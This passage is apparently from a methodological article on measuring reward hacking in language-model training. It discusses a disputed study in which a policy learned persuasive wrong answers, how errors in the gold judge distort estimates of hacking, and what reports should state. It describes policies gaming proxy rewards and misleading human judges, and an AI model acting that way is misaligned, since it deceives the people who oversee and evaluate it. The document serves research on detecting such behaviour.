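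The problem first became apparent in a repeat of the training, where each policy chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published starting checkpoint chose B for 88.5% of questions, so counting the letters before any training would have exposed the problem.

They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because they needed a model that could read longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering. In a third version, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the full story.

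| Version | Full story | Model and prompts | Accuracy, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | Old | About 52% → about 50% |
| All changes | Yes | New | 49% → 72% |
| Story removed again | No | New | Stayed close to chance (50%) |

The proxy reward rose in the original version while accuracy fell slightly. With all the changes, both rose. Including the full story clearly determined whether the model learned the task.

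Chandna and colleagues attribute the hacking in the original simulation entirely to the missing story, but accuracy did not fall when they removed the story again in the third version. The new model or prompts must therefore have been enough to stop the decline. Whether the third version shows hacking also depends on the definition, because the looser one counts a rising proxy with flat accuracy as hacking.

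The original team replied that flawed supervision was the point of the experiment. They argued that people with limited time can't check a long article either, and that earlier research on supervising AI had also withheld the text from judges. They said that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that developers with less computing power still face the problem. They added that they never prompted the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for deception. Chandna and colleagues answered that the judges in the earlier research had other help, such as quotations checked against the text, and that the original paper mentions neither limitation.

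The reply is convincing about the judge, since human reviewers often approve work they can't fully check, but less so about the policy. A policy that can't see the evidence can't learn to be right, so training can only make it more persuasive. The experiment is evidence that training can produce persuasive wrong answers under those conditions, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens when honest improvement is also possible.

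The critique is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues retrained models in only one of the study's settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. They found that the programming experiment also cut off roughly a third of its prompts, but did not retrain that model. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only how much the study shows about it.

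Two checks before training would catch most such faults. The first is to give a strong model exactly what the policy will receive and see whether it can do the task. The second is to give the judge matched right and wrong answers and see whether it can tell them apart.

A setup can also hide hacking by making the task too hard to learn. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, which tests a method for preventing reward hacking, found no hacking in its runs with a learned approval signal. But those runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and the paper acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

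### When the gold reward is wrong

Even a sound setup needs a gold reward, and errors in the gold reward can move the estimate in either direction. Suppose training raises a policy's true correctness from 0.50 to 0.60 and its proxy reward from 0.55 to 0.85. Four gold judges with different errors would give different results.

| Gold judge | Correct answers it passes | Wrong answers it passes, before → after | Measured correctness | Final gap | Spurious share |
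|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% → 0% | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.25 | 67% |
| Strict | 70% | 0% → 0% | 0.35 → 0.42 | 0.43 | 77% |
| Lenient | 100% | 20% → 20% | 0.60 → 0.68 | 0.17 | 73% |
| Shares the proxy's weakness | 100% | 20% → 50% | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.05 | 33% |

The strict judge overstates the final gap. With the last judge, the measured gap nearly disappears because that judge increasingly passes the wrong answers that the proxy scores highly. The lenient judge understates the final gap but overstates the spurious share, because there are fewer wrong answers for it to pass by mistake as the answers improve.

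If the judge's error rates stay constant, a simple rule covers these cases:

measured gain = true gain × (pass rate for correct answers − pass rate for wrong answers)

For the lenient judge, the bracket is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and dividing the measured gain of 0.08 by 0.8 recovers the true gain of 0.10. Applying the same correction to the last judge increases the error. It turns a measured gain of 0.20 into 0.25 and lowers the spurious share from 33% to 17%, when the true share is 67%. The correction reuses error rates across models, which, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), requires the judge to err equally on each of them. The paper also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If the bracket is 0.1, an error of 0.02 in the measured gain becomes an error of 0.20 in the corrected gain.

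A judge that looks for hacks can go from overstating their rate to understating it during a single run, as hacks become more common. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes this effect for content moderation. If a judge catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers, it reports 6.7% when the true rate is 2%, but 56% when the true rate is 60%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer-transaction agents, concludes that a reported rate of zero places no limit on the true failure rate without independent human labels.

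Repeating an evaluation with a different gold reward shows how much the conclusion depends on that choice. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. This method would not reveal a bias shared by all ten, so it can supplement human checks but not replace them.

### What a report should state

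Many published evaluations omit even basic measures of uncertainty. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A report on reward hacking should state:

1. The average proxy reward and the average true reward, separately, for every policy. The same gap can accompany a large improvement or a serious decline.
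2. How the experimenters put the two rewards on a common scale, including the zero point and any recalibration, because these choices can change the spurious share without any change in behaviour. If no common scale exists, they can report the share of the available true gain instead, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues and Wen and colleagues do, because its units cancel.
3. Which policy serves as the reference, what it trained on, and the prompts and sampling settings for its evaluation. It may already use the exploit, or a poor setup may have lowered its score.
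4. What the gold reward is, what information it receives, and how often it errs on the outputs of each policy. An error rate from before training may no longer apply afterwards.
5. What each control run changed, and its final score on both rewards. Readers need to know that an honest policy could have done well and that the control did not find an exploit of its own.
6. The number of training seeds, the result of each, how many candidates the experimenters tried and how they chose the checkpoint. Without this, readers can't tell a typical result from the luckiest of many.
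7. The unit of analysis, such as the prompt, the response or the training run, with a standard error for the paired difference at that level. Treating related items as independent makes results look too certain. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.
8. The rule for calling a policy a hacker, with its threshold, and whether the experimenters chose it before seeing the results. The definitions disagree about the same numbers, so a rule chosen afterwards can produce whichever verdict the experimenters prefer. A claim that no hacking occurred needs a rule too, namely the largest fall in true reward that the experimenters would treat as negligible, and enough data to rule out anything larger.
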